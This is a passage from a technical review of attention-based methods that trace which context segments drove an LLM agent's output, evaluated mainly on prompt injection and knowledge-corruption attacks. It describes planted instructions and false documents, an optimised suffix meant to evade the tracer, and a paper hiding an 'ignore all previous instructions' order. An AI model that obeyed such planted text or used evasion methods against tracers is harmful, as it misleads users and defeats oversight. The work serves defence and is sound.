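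RTBAS then applies an access rule to the result. The developer labels regions as trusted or untrusted, and as public or private. RTBAS combines the labels of the regions that the classifier marks as relevant, blanks out every region whose label is more restrictive than the combined one, and lets the model write its next tool call from what remains. If the classifier marks the web page as irrelevant and every relevant region is trusted, the agent doesn't see Mallory's text when it writes the payment. If the classifier marks the page as relevant, the page stays in, the payment is labeled untrusted, and the user has to confirm it. Xu and colleagues name another method, MindGuard, that uses attention to screen what a tool call depends on.

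### Sightline: three numbers for every head

Sightline, the tool that Xu and colleagues built, delays the reduction to one number for as long as possible. For each segment and each head, it computes

$$\bar m = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in Q} m_t(S), \qquad \hat m = \max_{t \in Q} m_t(S), \qquad \pi = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{t \in Q}\sum_{i=2}^{P} a_{ti}$$

where $Q$ is the set of $n$ positions at which the model predicts an output token, and $P$ is the number of tokens in the prompt. The first number is the head's average reading mass for the segment and the second is its peak. The third is the head's average attention to the whole prompt except the first token, which often acts as a sink. Sightline keeps $\log \bar m$, $\log \hat m$ and $\log(\bar m/\pi)$, after adding a tiny constant so that it never takes the logarithm of zero.

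The peak shows when a head attends strongly to a segment for only a few positions. If a head gives the supplier record 0.9 at the two positions where the agent writes the account number and nothing at the other 18, the peak is 0.9 but the average is only 0.09. The relative share $\bar m/\pi$ helps with heads that put most of their attention on the first token or on the output itself. If such a head gives the prompt only 0.04 in total and the record an average of 0.02, the record receives half of the head's attention to the prompt.

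For short outputs, it matters which token positions the attention is measured from. A transformer predicts each token at the position before it, so it predicts a one-word answer at the last token of the prompt. Sightline measures attention there. AttnTrace's formula uses attention from the output tokens themselves, so for a one-word answer it measures attention after the model has predicted the answer. In a long output, the two sets of positions are nearly the same.

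For Qwen3-8B, with 1,152 heads, this gives 3,456 numbers per segment. A logistic regression multiplies each number by a learned weight and adds the products to get a score $z$. It then estimates the probability that the segment reached the output as $1/(1+e^{-z})$. Sightline gave the query a score of +5.7 and the unused delimiter a score of −6.7, which correspond to probabilities of 99.7% and 0.1%.

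Xu and colleagues trained a model with 3,456 weights on only 4,781 labelled pairs of a segment and an output, so it could have memorised chance patterns in the data. They penalised large weights to reduce this risk, and tested the model on programs that were not in the training data. When they shuffled the training labels, the AUROC fell to between 0.46 and 0.48, about the level of guessing, so the model's performance depended on the real labels.

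Sightline keeps the heads separate because averaging them loses the information needed to tell a used segment from an unused one. In the example of heads A and C, the page's weights of 0.6 and 1 average to 0.8, and the record's weights of 0.4 and 0 average to 0.2. No later step can recover from these averages that one head cancels the other. With separate heads, the regression can subtract head C's attention by giving it a negative coefficient. Averaging the heads within each layer lowered Sightline's Macro-F1 by 6.6 to 13.7 points, depending on the model.

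The logarithm seems to matter more than the choice of three statistics. Keeping only one statistic, or dropping one, changed Macro-F1 by at most 1.1 points on three of the four models and 2.3 on the fourth. But when Xu and colleagues used the same labels to train on AT2's features, which are plain averages for each head, Macro-F1 reached only 75.8 to 81.0, compared with 81.1 to 86.7 for Sightline. A likely reason is that much of the useful variation is among small weights. A rise from 0.001 to 0.01 is much smaller than a rise from 0.5 to 0.6 on a plain scale, but larger on a log scale.

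The log scale also helps explain why norm weighting, which multiplies each attention weight by the length of the transformed value vector, did not improve Sightline on Qwen3-8B. If a head's vectors are all about equally long, the multiplication adds the same constant to every logarithm, and Sightline removes that constant when it subtracts each feature's average before training. Only differences in length between tokens could add new information. The result is weaker evidence about direct averaging, where norm weighting could make more difference because a head that produces very short vectors otherwise counts as much as any other.

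### Time, labels and memory

The learned methods are trained to predict the labels in their training data, so those labels also determine what a score means. AT2 estimates the effect of removing a segment, Sightline estimates reach, and RTBAS estimates a dependency that its developers labelled.

| Method | Training data | Work for each output |
|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | none | one forward pass |
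| AttnTrace | none | 30 forward passes, each on 40% of the segments |
| AT2 | 2,000 outputs, with 32 removals each | at most one forward pass |
| RTBAS | 40 labelled agent tasks | a forward and a backward pass, then the LSTM |
| Sightline | 4,781 labelled segment-output pairs | one forward pass |

AT2's training takes about 64,000 forward passes (single runs of the model over a text) for each model it traces. According to Cohen-Wang and colleagues, methods that repeat removals for every output need at least 32 passes per output for similar quality, so AT2 makes up for its training passes after about 2,000 outputs. Sightline's main expense is labeling its training pairs. A commercial language model takes about 13 seconds and $0.041 to judge one pair, and Xu and colleagues used three such models, for a total of roughly $590.

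On long contexts, AttnTrace is much slower than a single pass but much faster than removal-based methods. With contexts averaging about 11,000 words, Wang, Geng and colleagues measured 2.1 seconds for direct averaging, 2.6 for AT2, 21.7 for AttnTrace and 404 for TracLLM, the removal-based method from the same research group. AttnTrace takes about ten times as long as direct averaging, roughly as expected from its settings, since 30 passes over 40% of the context process as much text as 12 full passes. The subsets are independent, so an operator with several GPUs could process them in parallel.

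Xu and colleagues report very different times, 0.11 to 0.21 seconds for AttnTrace and 0.12 to 0.20 for Sightline. Their prompts came from ordinary programs and contained fewer than two segments on average, and they used AttnTrace's subsets only for calls with three or more. Their results are therefore weak evidence of how long either method would take in a session with dozens of documents. RTBAS and the removal methods took 1.5 to 2.8 times as long as Sightline on the same calls. Sightline can also collect its numbers while the model is writing, which slowed Qwen3-8B by about 2%.

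Memory becomes the tighter limit as a session grows. A full attention map holds one weight for every pair of tokens in every head, so doubling the context quadruples its size. With the 1,152 heads in Qwen3-8B, a context of 30,000 tokens produces 1,152 × 30,000², or about a trillion, weights, which take up two terabytes at two bytes each. Half of the weights are always zero because no token attends to later ones, but storing only the other half still takes one terabyte.

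Fast implementations such as FlashAttention avoid the problem by never storing the whole map, but this leaves the tracer no saved weights to read. The tracer can instead recompute the weights it needs, which are only the rows of the map that belong to the output. For a payment call of 20 tokens, those rows hold 1,152 × 20 × 30,000 weights, or about 1.4 gigabytes, and their size grows only in proportion to the length of the context. AT2 recomputes them from the model's saved hidden states (the vectors in the residual stream), which Cohen-Wang and colleagues found more than twice as fast as a forward pass. Sightline also recomputes only the rows it needs. This is harder for RTBAS, which also needs a gradient for each weight.

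Even without full maps, a long context uses a lot of memory. At 30,000 tokens, direct averaging with Llama-3.1-8B used 74.8 gigabytes, nearly all the memory on an 80-gigabyte GPU. AttnTrace used 39.9 gigabytes because it never loads more than 40% of the segments at once.

None of these methods can access the attention of a closed model such as GPT-5. All except direct averaging and AT2 have a workaround, which is to run an open model on the recorded context and output and use its attention instead. Wang, Geng and colleagues traced GPT-5's outputs with Llama-3.1-8B, and Zhong and colleagues analysed agents built on GPT-4o and Claude with the small model OPT-125m. In the latter study, the scores were less clear for Claude than for GPT-4o. On a scale where the most important token in the context gets 1, about 14% of the scores for real dependencies fell below 0.2 with GPT-4o, but 44% did with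 Claude.

A stand-in model can show which text would explain the output to another reader of the same transcript, and often that is the text that caused it. But it can't detect quirks specific to the closed model, such as sensitivity to wording that doesn't affect the stand-in. Xu and colleagues ran four small open models on each other's calls and found that Macro-F1 was within about four points of each model's score on its own calls. This is encouraging, but a large commercial model may differ more from its stand-in than these four differ from each other.

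## How accurately do attention scores find the text responsible?

Attention scores find most of the text an attacker has planted when an investigator already knows that the output is bad. They are much less accurate at identifying which inputs the model used for an ordinary output, unless a classifier trained on labelled examples weighs the scores. AttnTrace beat nearly every rival when its developers tested it on attacks planted in long contexts, but it ranked near the bottom when Xu and colleagues ran it on prompts from ordinary programs.

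### Planted text in long contexts

Wang, Geng and colleagues tested AttnTrace on two kinds of attack. For prompt injection, they used Wikipedia passages (from the MuSiQue dataset), stories (NarrativeQA) and meeting transcripts (QMSum), each with a question to answer. The average length ranged from 10,614 words for the transcripts to 18,409 for the stories. GPT-3.5 wrote a wrong answer to each question, and the researchers inserted, at five random places in the document, an instruction to give that answer. They split the documents into 100-word segments and counted a segment as malicious if it contained any part of an instruction.

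In a knowledge corruption attack, the attacker plants false documents instead of instructions. Each question came with 50 texts retrieved from a database of millions, including five false ones that supported a wrong answer. HotpotQA is one of the three question sets used for this attack.

Every method returned the five segments it ranked highest. Llama-3.1-8B wrote the answers and supplied the attention weights. The table gives precision, recall and seconds per answer.

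| Method | MuSiQue (instructions) | Time | HotpotQA (false documents) | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct averaging | 0.77 / 0.63 | 2.1 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 0.8 |
| AT2 | 0.87 / 0.71 | 2.6 | 0.66 / 0.66 | 1.5 |
| Removal test | 0.17 / 0.13 | 192.1 | 0.27 / 0.27 | 27.1 |
| Shapley values | 0.68 / 0.55 | 455.9 | 0.75 / 0.75 | 145.5 |
| ContextCite | 0.72 / 0.60 | 410.7 | 0.74 / 0.74 | 170.2 |
| Single-text test | 0.94 / 0.77 | 4.2 | 0.77 / 0.77 | 2.1 |
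| TracLLM | 0.94 / 0.77 | 403.7 | 0.80 / 0.80 | 135.3 |
| AttnTrace | 0.99 / 0.81 | 21.7 | 0.95 / 0.95 | 8.1 |

On the other four datasets, AttnTrace had a precision of 0.89 to 0.99, against 0.72 to 0.87 for direct averaging.

AttnTrace's recall of 0.81 on MuSiQue is close to the maximum of about 0.82 for a method that returns only five segments. The five instructions produced about six malicious segments because some instructions straddled the boundary between two segments.

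AttnTrace's lead over other methods depends on the model and the attack. With Qwen-2-7B in place of Llama, TracLLM and AttnTrace were within about a point of each other on all three sets of injected instructions, so AttnTrace's only real advantage there was speed. AttnTrace kept a clear lead on false documents, scoring 0.99 against 0.89 on HotpotQA. RAGOrigin, a tracer designed for systems that retrieve documents, matched or beat AttnTrace's precision on all six datasets with Llama and took less time, but it did much worse when the attack depended on several planted texts in combination.

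### What the removal-based methods do

Removal-based methods rerun the model with parts of the context missing. The removal test did worst of all the methods in the table because when one planted instruction is removed, the other four still cause the wrong answer.

The single-text test instead gives the model one segment at a time and measures how likely the recorded output becomes. It works well here because any one of the planted texts is enough to produce the wrong answer. On MuSiQue, its precision was within five points of AttnTrace's, and it took a fifth of the time.

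Shapley values, which come from game theory, average over many combinations. The method adds the segments to an empty context one by one in a random order and records how much each addition raises the probability of the output. Over $N$ random orders, the score of a segment $T_i$ is

$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{b=1}^{N}\left[\,p(O \mid I, R_b \cup T_i) - p(O \mid I, R_b)\,\right]$$

where $O$ is the output, $I$ the instruction and $R_b$ the set of segments added before $T_i$ in order $b$. This needs many orders to be accurate. If any of five planted instructions is enough, only the one that comes first in an order gets credit. With the five orders used for the injection tests, a given instruction has a chance of $0.8^5$, or about 33%, of never coming first. That may explain much of the gap between the precision of 0.68 on MuSiQue and a perfect score.

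ContextCite, by Cohen-Wang and colleagues, also hides random sets of segments, but then fits a linear model that predicts the output's probability from which segments are present. Each segment's weight in that model is its score. The model is fitted with Lasso, which pushes most weights to zero and so suits contexts where few segments matter. Wang, Zou and colleagues ran ContextCite with 500 random sets per output instead of the default 64, to give it about as much computing time as their own method, TracLLM.

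TracLLM saves time by searching through groups of segments. If the context has 200 segments and the investigator wants five, TracLLM repeatedly halves the context to get eight groups of 25, scores each group with a removal-based method and keeps the five highest-scoring groups. It splits those into ten smaller groups, again keeps the top five, and continues until each group holds one segment. This takes about six rounds, with at most ten groups to score in each.

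TracLLM makes its scores more accurate by averaging only the largest increases in probability that a group produced, for example the top 20%, because a group may matter in only a few of the random orders. It also runs the search with several removal-based methods and gives each segment its highest score from any of them. On MuSiQue and QMSum, TracLLM's precision and recall matched those of the single-text test to two decimal places, but it took roughly 90 times as long. On HotpotQA, it scored three points higher.

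Wang, Zou and colleagues proved that TracLLM finds every responsible text in two idealised cases: when the output appears only if all of those texts are present, and when any one of them is enough. The proof requires exact Shapley values and a $K$ at least as large as the number of responsible texts. The experiments estimated Shapley values from a few random orders of the texts, and $K$ was often smaller than the number of malicious segments, so the proof does not cover these experiments.

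### Why this is easier than live monitoring

Deleting the segments that AttnTrace found usually stopped the attack. Wang, Geng and colleagues planted three texts per question and measured how often the model gave the attacker's answer before and after they deleted AttnTrace's top five segments. Across six styles of injection on MuSiQue, this rate fell from 57–86% to 1–3%. For false documents on NQ, a set of search questions, it fell from 49% to 4%. The model gave the attacker's answer 6% of the time without an attack, so the deletion removed essentially the whole effect.

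If three planted texts each occupy one segment, a tracer that returns five segments must include two harmless ones, so its precision can't exceed 3/5, or 0.60. AttnTrace reached 0.59 on NQ. It reached 0.69 on MuSiQue because instructions that straddled a boundary raised the number of malicious segments to about 3.7. These low figures reflect the fixed number of returned segments more than errors in the ranking. Deleting all five segments still removes about two harmless ones, though, and attack success doesn't measure whether the model then answers the question correctly.

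Live monitoring would be harder, because most of the outputs a monitor checks are harmless. This test measured AttnTrace's precision only on attacked contexts, so it doesn't show how often a monitor would raise false alarms. A monitor also needs a score threshold that works across many sessions, whereas an investigator only needs the texts within one session to be ranked correctly.

The planted text was also conspicuous. Each injected instruction repeated the user's question and stated the wrong answer that the model went on to give. A plain text search for that answer would probably have found most of the instructions, but the comparison doesn't include one. In a real-life example, researchers hid an instruction in a paper to make language models review it favourably. GPT-4o-mini read the 18,350-word text and recommended acceptance. AttnTrace took 36 seconds to rank the segment with the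 hidden instruction first, but that segment was conspicuous too, because it began with an order in capital letters to ignore all previous instructions.

Wang, Geng and colleagues tried to make the planted text harder to find with their method, AttnTrace. They used an optimisation program to search for 20 extra tokens that would keep the attack working while lowering the attention on the planted text. The attack succeeded in 94 to 98% of cases, and AttnTrace still ranked the planted text first every time. This is encouraging, but the test used only 50 questions with ten harmless documents each. The program also minimised the average attention over all tokens of the planted text, while AttnTrace scores only the five with the most attention. An attacker who targeted those five might do better.

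### Deciding what ordinary outputs used

Xu and colleagues tested methods in a setting closer to monitoring. They collected 4,918 segment-output pairs for each of four small open models. The pairs came from programs in 2,103 repository families, each made up of a code repository and its copies. Most segments were harmless, and most influenced the output. For each pair, a method had to decide whether the segment influenced the output, using the same threshold for all programs, none of which it had seen during training.

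The table gives the range across the four models. Reporting every segment would give a Macro-F1 of about 47. The last column covers the 20% of outputs each model was most confident about.

| Method | Macro-F1, all outputs | AUROC, most confident fifth |
|---|---|---|
| Sightline | 81.1–86.7 | 0.909–0.960 |
| Replacement | 78.7–80.5 | 0.873–0.901 |
| ContextCite | 76.6–79.1 | 0.894–0.902 |
| Removal test | 75.2–78.8 | 0.842–0.889 |
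| RTBAS | 72.9–74.1 | 0.828–0.885 |
| AT2 | 71.3–75.9 | 0.879–0.894 |
| AttnTrace | 65.2–70.3 | 0.786–0.863 |
| GIF, 32 tokens | 59.6–67.8 | 0.625–0.753 |

Replacement swaps a segment's content for an alternative written by a language model and measures how much less likely the recorded output becomes. GIF uses gradients.

The removal test, which had only 17% precision on MuSiQue, beat AttnTrace here on every model. The responsible text usually appears only once in these prompts, so deleting it changes the output. The two rankings differ because a tracer's accuracy depends heavily on whether the context contains several texts that could each produce the same output.

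AttnTrace was also working outside its intended task, which is to rank dozens of segments within one long context. Most of these calls had too few segments for its random subsets, so they tested only its averaging over the five tokens that received the most attention. A single threshold for all prompts is also hard to set, because attention weights get smaller as a prompt grows. A score that is high in a prompt of 2,000 tokens may be low in one of 100.

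Sightline had further advantages in the comparison. Its developers wrote the versions of all seven rivals, and it learned from thousands of labelled examples, while AttnTrace learns only a threshold from labels. To check how much the labels mattered, Xu and colleagues used the same labels to train a classifier on each rival's scores, the text lengths and the number of segments. All seven still trailed Sightline by 3.2 to 23.8 points, so labels alone are unlikely to explain its lead. The lead over replacement and ContextCite was not statistically significant on one model, Nemotron, which has attention in only 4 of its 42 layers.

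Another possible weakness is that three language models labelled both the training and test data, so Sightline could have learned their biases as well as the real pattern of influence. On 200 pairs that two of the researchers also labelled, agreement among all five labellers was 0.74, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. Language models also generated plausible values for the programs' inputs, because the researchers couldn't run thousands of programs with real users and accounts.

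Xu and colleagues ran a smaller experiment that did not use the labels. They wrote 150 prompts for each model, each with a unique name, word, number or web address in one segment. If the output contained that exact value, the value must have come from that segment. This happened in 476 outputs, and Sightline reported the segment for all of them. AttnTrace reported it for between 34 and 76% of them, depending on the model, and RTBAS for between 42 and 77%.

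Finding all 476 matters only because Sightline used the same threshold that gave it good precision elsewhere, since a method that reports everything would also find them all. With a lower threshold, AttnTrace would have found more but also made more false reports. Exact copying is also the easiest kind of influence to recognise. The experiment shows that Sightline rarely misses copied account numbers, but not that it would detect a web page that led the agent to choose a different supplier.

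### Why gradients fade on confident outputs

GIF, short for Geometric Information Flow, measures how sensitive an output is to small changes in a segment. Štorek, Holzer and colleagues (2026), in *GIF*, add small random changes to the vectors that represent the segment's tokens at the model's input. They define the flow as the mutual information between those changes and the next token, meaning how much the token reveals about the changes. Computing this exactly is too expensive for a large model, so GIF uses an upper bound:

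$$I(U;Y) \le \tfrac{1}{2}\log\det\left(\mathbf{I} + \sigma^2 J^\top F J\right) + o(\sigma^2), \qquad F = \mathrm{diag}(p) - pp^\top$$

Here $U$ is the random change, $\sigma^2$ its variance and $Y$ the next token. The matrix $J$ contains the derivatives of the logits (the model's raw scores for each possible token) with respect to the segment's vectors. The Fisher information matrix $F$ measures how much a small change in the logits alters the probabilities $p$. The error term $o(\sigma^2)$ becomes negligible as the changes shrink.

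The trouble is that the entries of $F$ shrink almost to zero as the agent nears certainty about what to write. Suppose the agent settling the refund dispute can write only two amounts, $899.99 or $1,074.99. If it gives them probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4, every entry of $F$ has a size of 0.6 × 0.4 = 0.24. At 0.99 and 0.01, the size is 0.0099, about 24 times smaller. The entries shrink this way even if the platform's order record determined the amount.

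Ordinary gradients shrink for the same reason. The derivative of $\log p_y$, the log-probability of the recorded token $y$, with respect to the logits is $e_y - p$, where $e_y$ has a 1 for that token and 0 elsewhere. For the two amounts, this is (0.4, −0.4) when the probability is 0.6 and (0.01, −0.01) when it is 0.99. Proposition 3.8 in the paper by Xu and colleagues turns this into general limits:

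$$\lVert\nabla_u \log p_y\rVert \le \sqrt{2}\,(1-p_y)\,\lVert J\rVert, \qquad \mathrm{tr}(J^\top F J) \le 2\,(1-p_{\max})\,\lVert J\rVert_F^2$$

where $u$ stands for the segment's vectors and $p_{\max}$ is the probability of the likeliest token. As long as $J$ stays bounded, both measures go to zero as the model becomes certain. Attention weights don't have this factor, because the model computes them before it turns the logits into probabilities.

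This is consistent with GIF's guarantee, which covers small changes but not reach. But confident outputs are common. For one in five of its outputs, Qwen3-8B gave all other tokens combined less than 1% of the probability. On the most confident fifth, the original version of GIF, which looks only at the next token, had an AUROC of 0.492 to 0.650. Xu and colleagues extended GIF to the first 32 output tokens, and this version did better but still trailed Sightline by 19 to 34 points.

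Part of this gap comes from comparing different outputs. Segments in the same call share the same $F$, so confidence lowers all their scores together and may not change their order. But most calls in this data had only one or two segments, so the AUROC mostly compared segments from different calls, where confidence could differ by orders of magnitude. GIF would probably work better than these figures suggest for an investigator ranking the segments behind one bad payment. RTBAS also uses gradients, yet its AUROC stayed above 0.82, perhaps partly because its inputs include each segment's share of the total score, which a factor common to all segments doesn't change.

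Štorek and colleagues report much better results for their method, with near-perfect recall on agent benchmarks and better performance than RTBAS. High recall can come from reporting too much, and they pair GIF with a language model that filters its reports. Their tests also used different tasks from the program calls, so the two sets of results are hard to compare directly.

Methods that change the input can also miss influences on confident outputs. Xu and colleagues regenerated Qwen3-8B's most confident outputs after replacing each segment with several values. In 84 cases, one replacement left the output unchanged but another for the same segment changed it. Sightline detected 79.8% of these influences, ContextCite 61.9% and the removal test 46.4%.

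### Tracing one model's output with another

Accuracy barely drops when the attention scores come from an open model instead of the model that wrote the output. When Wang, Geng and colleagues used Llama-3.1-8B to trace GPT-5's answers on MuSiQue with three planted instructions, AttnTrace reached a precision of 0.68 and a recall of 0.92, compared with 0.69 and 0.93 for Llama's own answers. On false documents from NQ, precision was 0.58 and recall was 0.97 for both models' answers. Results for other closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic were similar, with recall between 0.87 and 1.

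Deleting the segments that Llama identified reduced attack success on GPT-5 from 60% to 0% for injected instructions and from 42% to 4% for false documents. GPT-5 also gave the wrong answer 4% of the time without an attack. The deleted segments therefore included the text GPT-5 had relied on. However, this evidence comes from the deletion, not from Llama's attention, and an investigator who can query the closed model again can test any suspect text by deleting it in the same way.

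Xu and colleagues had four open models trace one another's outputs, and Macro-F1 was on average only 0.4 points lower than when a model traced its own. With Qwen3-8B standing in for the model that wrote the output, Sightline scored 14.3 to 15.5 points higher than a simple measure of shared wording between segment and output, so it was doing more than matching text.

All three other models traced Nemotron's outputs more accurately than Nemotron did, with a Macro-F1 of 83.2 to 84.3 against 81.1. These stand-ins had no access to Nemotron's computation, so their attention could only indicate which segments account for the output as text. That was enough to predict the labels, which also came from models reading only the text. Their attention doesn't show which heads or layers in Nemotron carried the information.

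## What happens when attention is spread over many segments?

The attention weights of a head must sum to one, so any text that draws attention lowers the weights on everything else. Tracing the responsible segment is hardest when other segments resemble it. In tests so far, long stretches of unrelated text have interfered much less. Attention sinks take a large share of the attention, but within one head they reduce every segment's weight by the same proportion.

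### Rivals, length and sinks

Suppose a model is writing the account number for a payment. In one attention head, with scores invented for illustration, one token on Mallory's web page has a query-key score of 6, after division by $\sqrt d$, and 999 other tokens each have a score of 0. Since $e^6$ is about 403 and $e^0$ is 1, the token on the web page gets 403/(403 + 999), or about 0.29, of the head's attention. The table shows how this share changes with different competing tokens.

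| Tokens in the context | Attention on the web page's token |
|---|---|
| One at 6, 999 at 0 | 0.29 |
| Five at 6, 995 at 0 | 0.13 |
| One at 6, 9,999 at 0 | 0.04 |
| One at 6, one sink at 8, 998 at 0 | 0.09 |

The second row shows dispersion. The five tokens together receive 0.67 of the attention, so the head attends more to the false account number than before, but less to each page that contains it. In the third row, the length of the context dilutes the attention. In the last row, a single attention sink receives 0.68.

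In every row, the web page's token gets 403 times as much attention as an ordinary token, because competitors change only the denominator of the softmax. If the scores stay the same, these effects therefore don't change the order of the existing segments within one head. They can change the results of methods that use a fixed threshold or average over heads. Suppose one head gives the web page a weight of 0.29, another gives the supplier record 0.20, and each gives the other segment almost nothing. Averaged over the two heads, the page ranks first, with 0.145 to the record's 0.10. If four copies of the page reduce its weight in the first head to 0.13, its average falls to 0.065 and the record ranks first.

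Bansal, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Let's (not) just put things in Context*, give a general limit. If at least $m$ other tokens have scores within $\Delta$ of a token's own score, its attention weight is at most

$$\frac{1}{1+m e^{-\Delta}}$$

For the first row of the table, with $m = 999$ and $\Delta = 6$, this gives the 0.29 above. To be guaranteed half the attention, a token's score must exceed that of every other token by the natural logarithm of the number of other tokens, which is 6.9 for 1,000 tokens, 9.2 for 10,000 and 13.8 for a million. *Long Context, Less Focus* (2026) contains a related theorem, in which the total attention on a fixed set of relevant tokens shrinks as the context grows, even if those tokens match the query better on average.

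### Length costs less than similar text

These results don't show how much more strongly real models attend to relevant text than to other text. Liu (2026) tested this in *Length Is Cheap, Competition Is Not*, using five open models with 0.5 to 3 billion parameters. Each context contained a statement such as "The secret code of the river is 4821" and ended with a question about that code. Liu filled the rest with either neutral text (random words, random numbers or one repeated sentence) or statements of the same form, some of which gave a different code for the river.

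With neutral text, Qwen2.5-1.5B answered 96 to 100% of the questions correctly at every length from 8,000 to 32,000 tokens. With competing statements in the same positions, it answered 11 to 21% correctly. Most of the drop came from statements that contradicted the right answer. In contexts of 2,048 tokens, a single contradiction cut the probability of the right code to roughly a quarter, while statements about other objects had almost no effect.

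The likely reason is that neutral text scores far below the relevant statement in the heads that matter. With a score lead of 12 instead of 6, a token would keep 0.84 of the attention among 32,000 others. One of the five models, OLMo-2-1B, did lose some accuracy with neutral text at 2,048 tokens, so the lead isn't equally large everywhere.

Earlier work by Du and colleagues attributed the loss of accuracy in long contexts to length itself. They hid the added tokens from the model's attention but kept the gap in position numbers, and accuracy still fell. Liu reproduced this drop, but found that hiding neutral text lowered Qwen2.5-1.5B's accuracy by 46 points at 32,000 tokens, while leaving the same text visible didn't lower it at all. Liu attributes the drop to the gap in position numbers, which models never encounter in training. This is good evidence that length alone does little harm when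 a model looks up a fact, though Liu found that padding with blank space lowered accuracy on exam questions.

Liu also measured attention on the relevant statement, using the eight heads that attended to it most in a short context. That attention fell from 0.51–0.77, depending on the model, to 0.17–0.31 when competing statements were present. It explained 35 to 58% of the variation in how much probability the right answer lost, while context length explained 2 to 8%. These are correlations from one artificial task. Every competing context of 4,096 tokens or more also contained a contradiction, so the test can't separate the effects of the two kinds of competing statement at those lengths.

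*LongGuard* (2026) provides similar evidence from guardrail models, which check text for unsafe content. As the text around an unsafe passage grew, attention shifted from the passage to that text. But when the researchers repeated the unsafe passage to fill the context, total attention to unsafe text was higher at 32,000 tokens than at about 250, though a single copy may still have received less.

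Low attention on a segment can therefore mean either that the segment has little influence or that it shares its influence with other segments. If the supplier record and the web page list different account numbers for Alice, less attention on the record may be a sign that the agent is about to use the wrong number, and a tracer would then be correct to give the record a low score. But if five pages all list Mallory's number, the attention on each page falls while their combined influence stays the same or grows.

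### What attention sinks take

Sinks receive much of the attention even in short contexts. *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models* (2026) measured where the 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attend in windows of 2,048 tokens. About 60% of the attention went to sinks, which the paper defines broadly as the start-of-text token, the first 64 positions, newlines and any token that receives more than 5% of a window's attention. Half of the rest went to the current token and nearby text, leaving about a fifth of the total for everything else.

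Training can change these shares. In *FocuSFT* (2026), 13.5% of a model's attention went to the content of its context after standard fine-tuning, compared with 41.4% after a fine-tuning method designed to counter dilution. The same tracer score may therefore mean different things for two versions of one model.

An attention sink at the start of the context is fairly harmless to a tracer, because it lowers the weights on all segments in a head by the same factor. Sightline's relative share corrects for this reduction. Sinks inside segments, such as newlines, are harder to correct for because they raise the scores of the segments that contain them.

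Newer models can avoid most of this attention to sinks. Rizwan, Salam and Uddin (2026), in *Do New Attention Mechanisms Actually Fix Attention Sinks at Million-Token Context?*, report that Qiu and colleagues found 46.7% of attention on the first token in a model with 15 billion parameters. The figure fell to 4.8% after they added a gate, a learned factor that can shrink a head's output to almost nothing. With the gate, a head that had nothing useful to copy could shrink its output instead of attending to a sink.

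Gates could also make attention weights harder to interpret. A gated head can attend heavily to the web page while its gate suppresses the output, like the heads in Proposition 3.4 that pass on nothing. A tracer for such a model should probably multiply each weight by the gate.

### A limit on attention to similar tokens

Wang, Geng and colleagues analyse dispersion with a limit on how much attention a single token can get when similar tokens compete. Take the $m$ tokens in the context that can lead the model to the recorded output, such as one token from each of five pages with Mallory's account number. Let $\alpha_{\max}$ be the largest attention weight that one head gives to any of them as it reads from the first output token. Proposition 1 in their paper states that

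$$\alpha_{\max} \le \frac{1}{1+(m-1)\exp\left[-\lVert q\rVert\,\sqrt{2m}\,\sqrt{\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)/d}\,\right]}$$

Here $\lVert q\rVert$ is the length of the query vector and $d$ is the number of entries in a key. $\Sigma$ is the covariance matrix of the $m$ keys, which describes how they vary around their average. Its largest eigenvalue, $\lambda_{\max}(\Sigma)$, is the variance of the keys in the direction where they vary most.

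The bound comes from the largest possible gap between two scores. If the variance of the $m$ keys is at most $\lambda_{\max}$ in every direction, any two of them can differ by at most $\sqrt{2m\lambda_{\max}}$ along the query's direction. Their scores can then differ by at most $G = \lVert q\rVert\sqrt{2m\lambda_{\max}/d}$, the quantity in the exponent. So each of the other $m-1$ tokens gets at least $e^{-G}$ times as much attention as the top one.

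If the keys are identical, $G$ is zero and the bound is $1/m$, or 0.20 for five tokens. The five tokens in the table got only 0.13 each because the rest of the attention went to ordinary tokens.

The bound is informative only when the keys are very similar, because $m$ also appears in the exponent. With invented values of 10 for $\lVert q\rVert$, 128 for $d$ and 1 for $\lambda_{\max}$, the bound rises from 0.80 for five tokens to 0.93 for twenty. Wang, Geng and colleagues argue that texts written for the same purpose produce similar keys, which would keep $\lambda_{\max}$ small. In one example with ten false documents, the keys of the documents' last tokens formed a cluster. The proposition therefore explains dispersion among near-copies, but it doesn't prove that adding false texts always lowers the maximum.

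The experiment is more convincing. Wang, Geng and colleagues added false documents to HotpotQA contexts and removed an equal number of clean ones, keeping the total length the same. As the number of false documents rose, the largest attention weight on any of their tokens, averaged over questions and layers, fell steadily, and length can't explain this fall. But the test measured only one token's weight, and a document can still rank first when the token with the most attention receives less of it.

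### When random subsets help

AttnTrace counters dispersion by using random subsets of the documents, which leave out some of the text that would otherwise split the attention. If five of 50 documents are false and each subset holds 20, a subset that contains a given false document also contains, on average, 1.6 of the other four. If the false documents in a subset split all the attention equally, each one's average share would rise from 0.20 in the full context to 0.47 in the subsets that contain it. On HotpotQA with ten false documents, Wang, Geng and colleagues found that AttnTrace scored false documents higher, relative to the average document, than direct averaging did.

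Subsets can be too small as well as too large. As Wang, Geng and colleagues increased the share of segments in each subset, precision and recall first rose, then levelled off and finally fell. When each subset holds only 10% of the segments, each segment appears in about three of the 30 subsets, so its score depends heavily on chance. When each subset holds every segment, attention is again spread over all of them.

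This approach works poorly when many documents are false. If 25 of the 50 documents are false, a typical subset containing one false document still includes about nine other false ones. If an attacker controls every segment, there is no clean text for comparison, and Wang, Geng and colleagues claim only that AttnTrace could then rank the malicious texts.

Sampling subsets also can't remove competing text that appears in every subset. AttnTrace samples from the documents and keeps the user's instruction in place, so if the instruction repeats the account number, it competes for attention in all 30 subsets. Sampling can't separate competing pieces of text within one segment either.

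### Segments that work only together

Some outputs depend on two segments together. Wang, Geng and colleagues tested one attack in which two texts are meant to produce a false answer only in combination. The first text gives two answers to a question, a true one from Wikipedia and a false one from an entertainment magazine. The second tells the model to answer that question from the magazine.

The removal test suits this case. Deleting either text stops the false answer, so both texts get a high score. The single-text test did well on repeated instructions, but it would give both texts a low score here.

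AttnTrace found these pairs about as well as TracLLM, the removal-based search, and much faster. Both methods returned five segments.

| Attack with two cooperating texts | Method | Precision | Recall | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Injected instructions | AttnTrace | 0.42 | 0.98 | 21.0 |
| Injected instructions | TracLLM | 0.43 | 0.98 | 388.5 |
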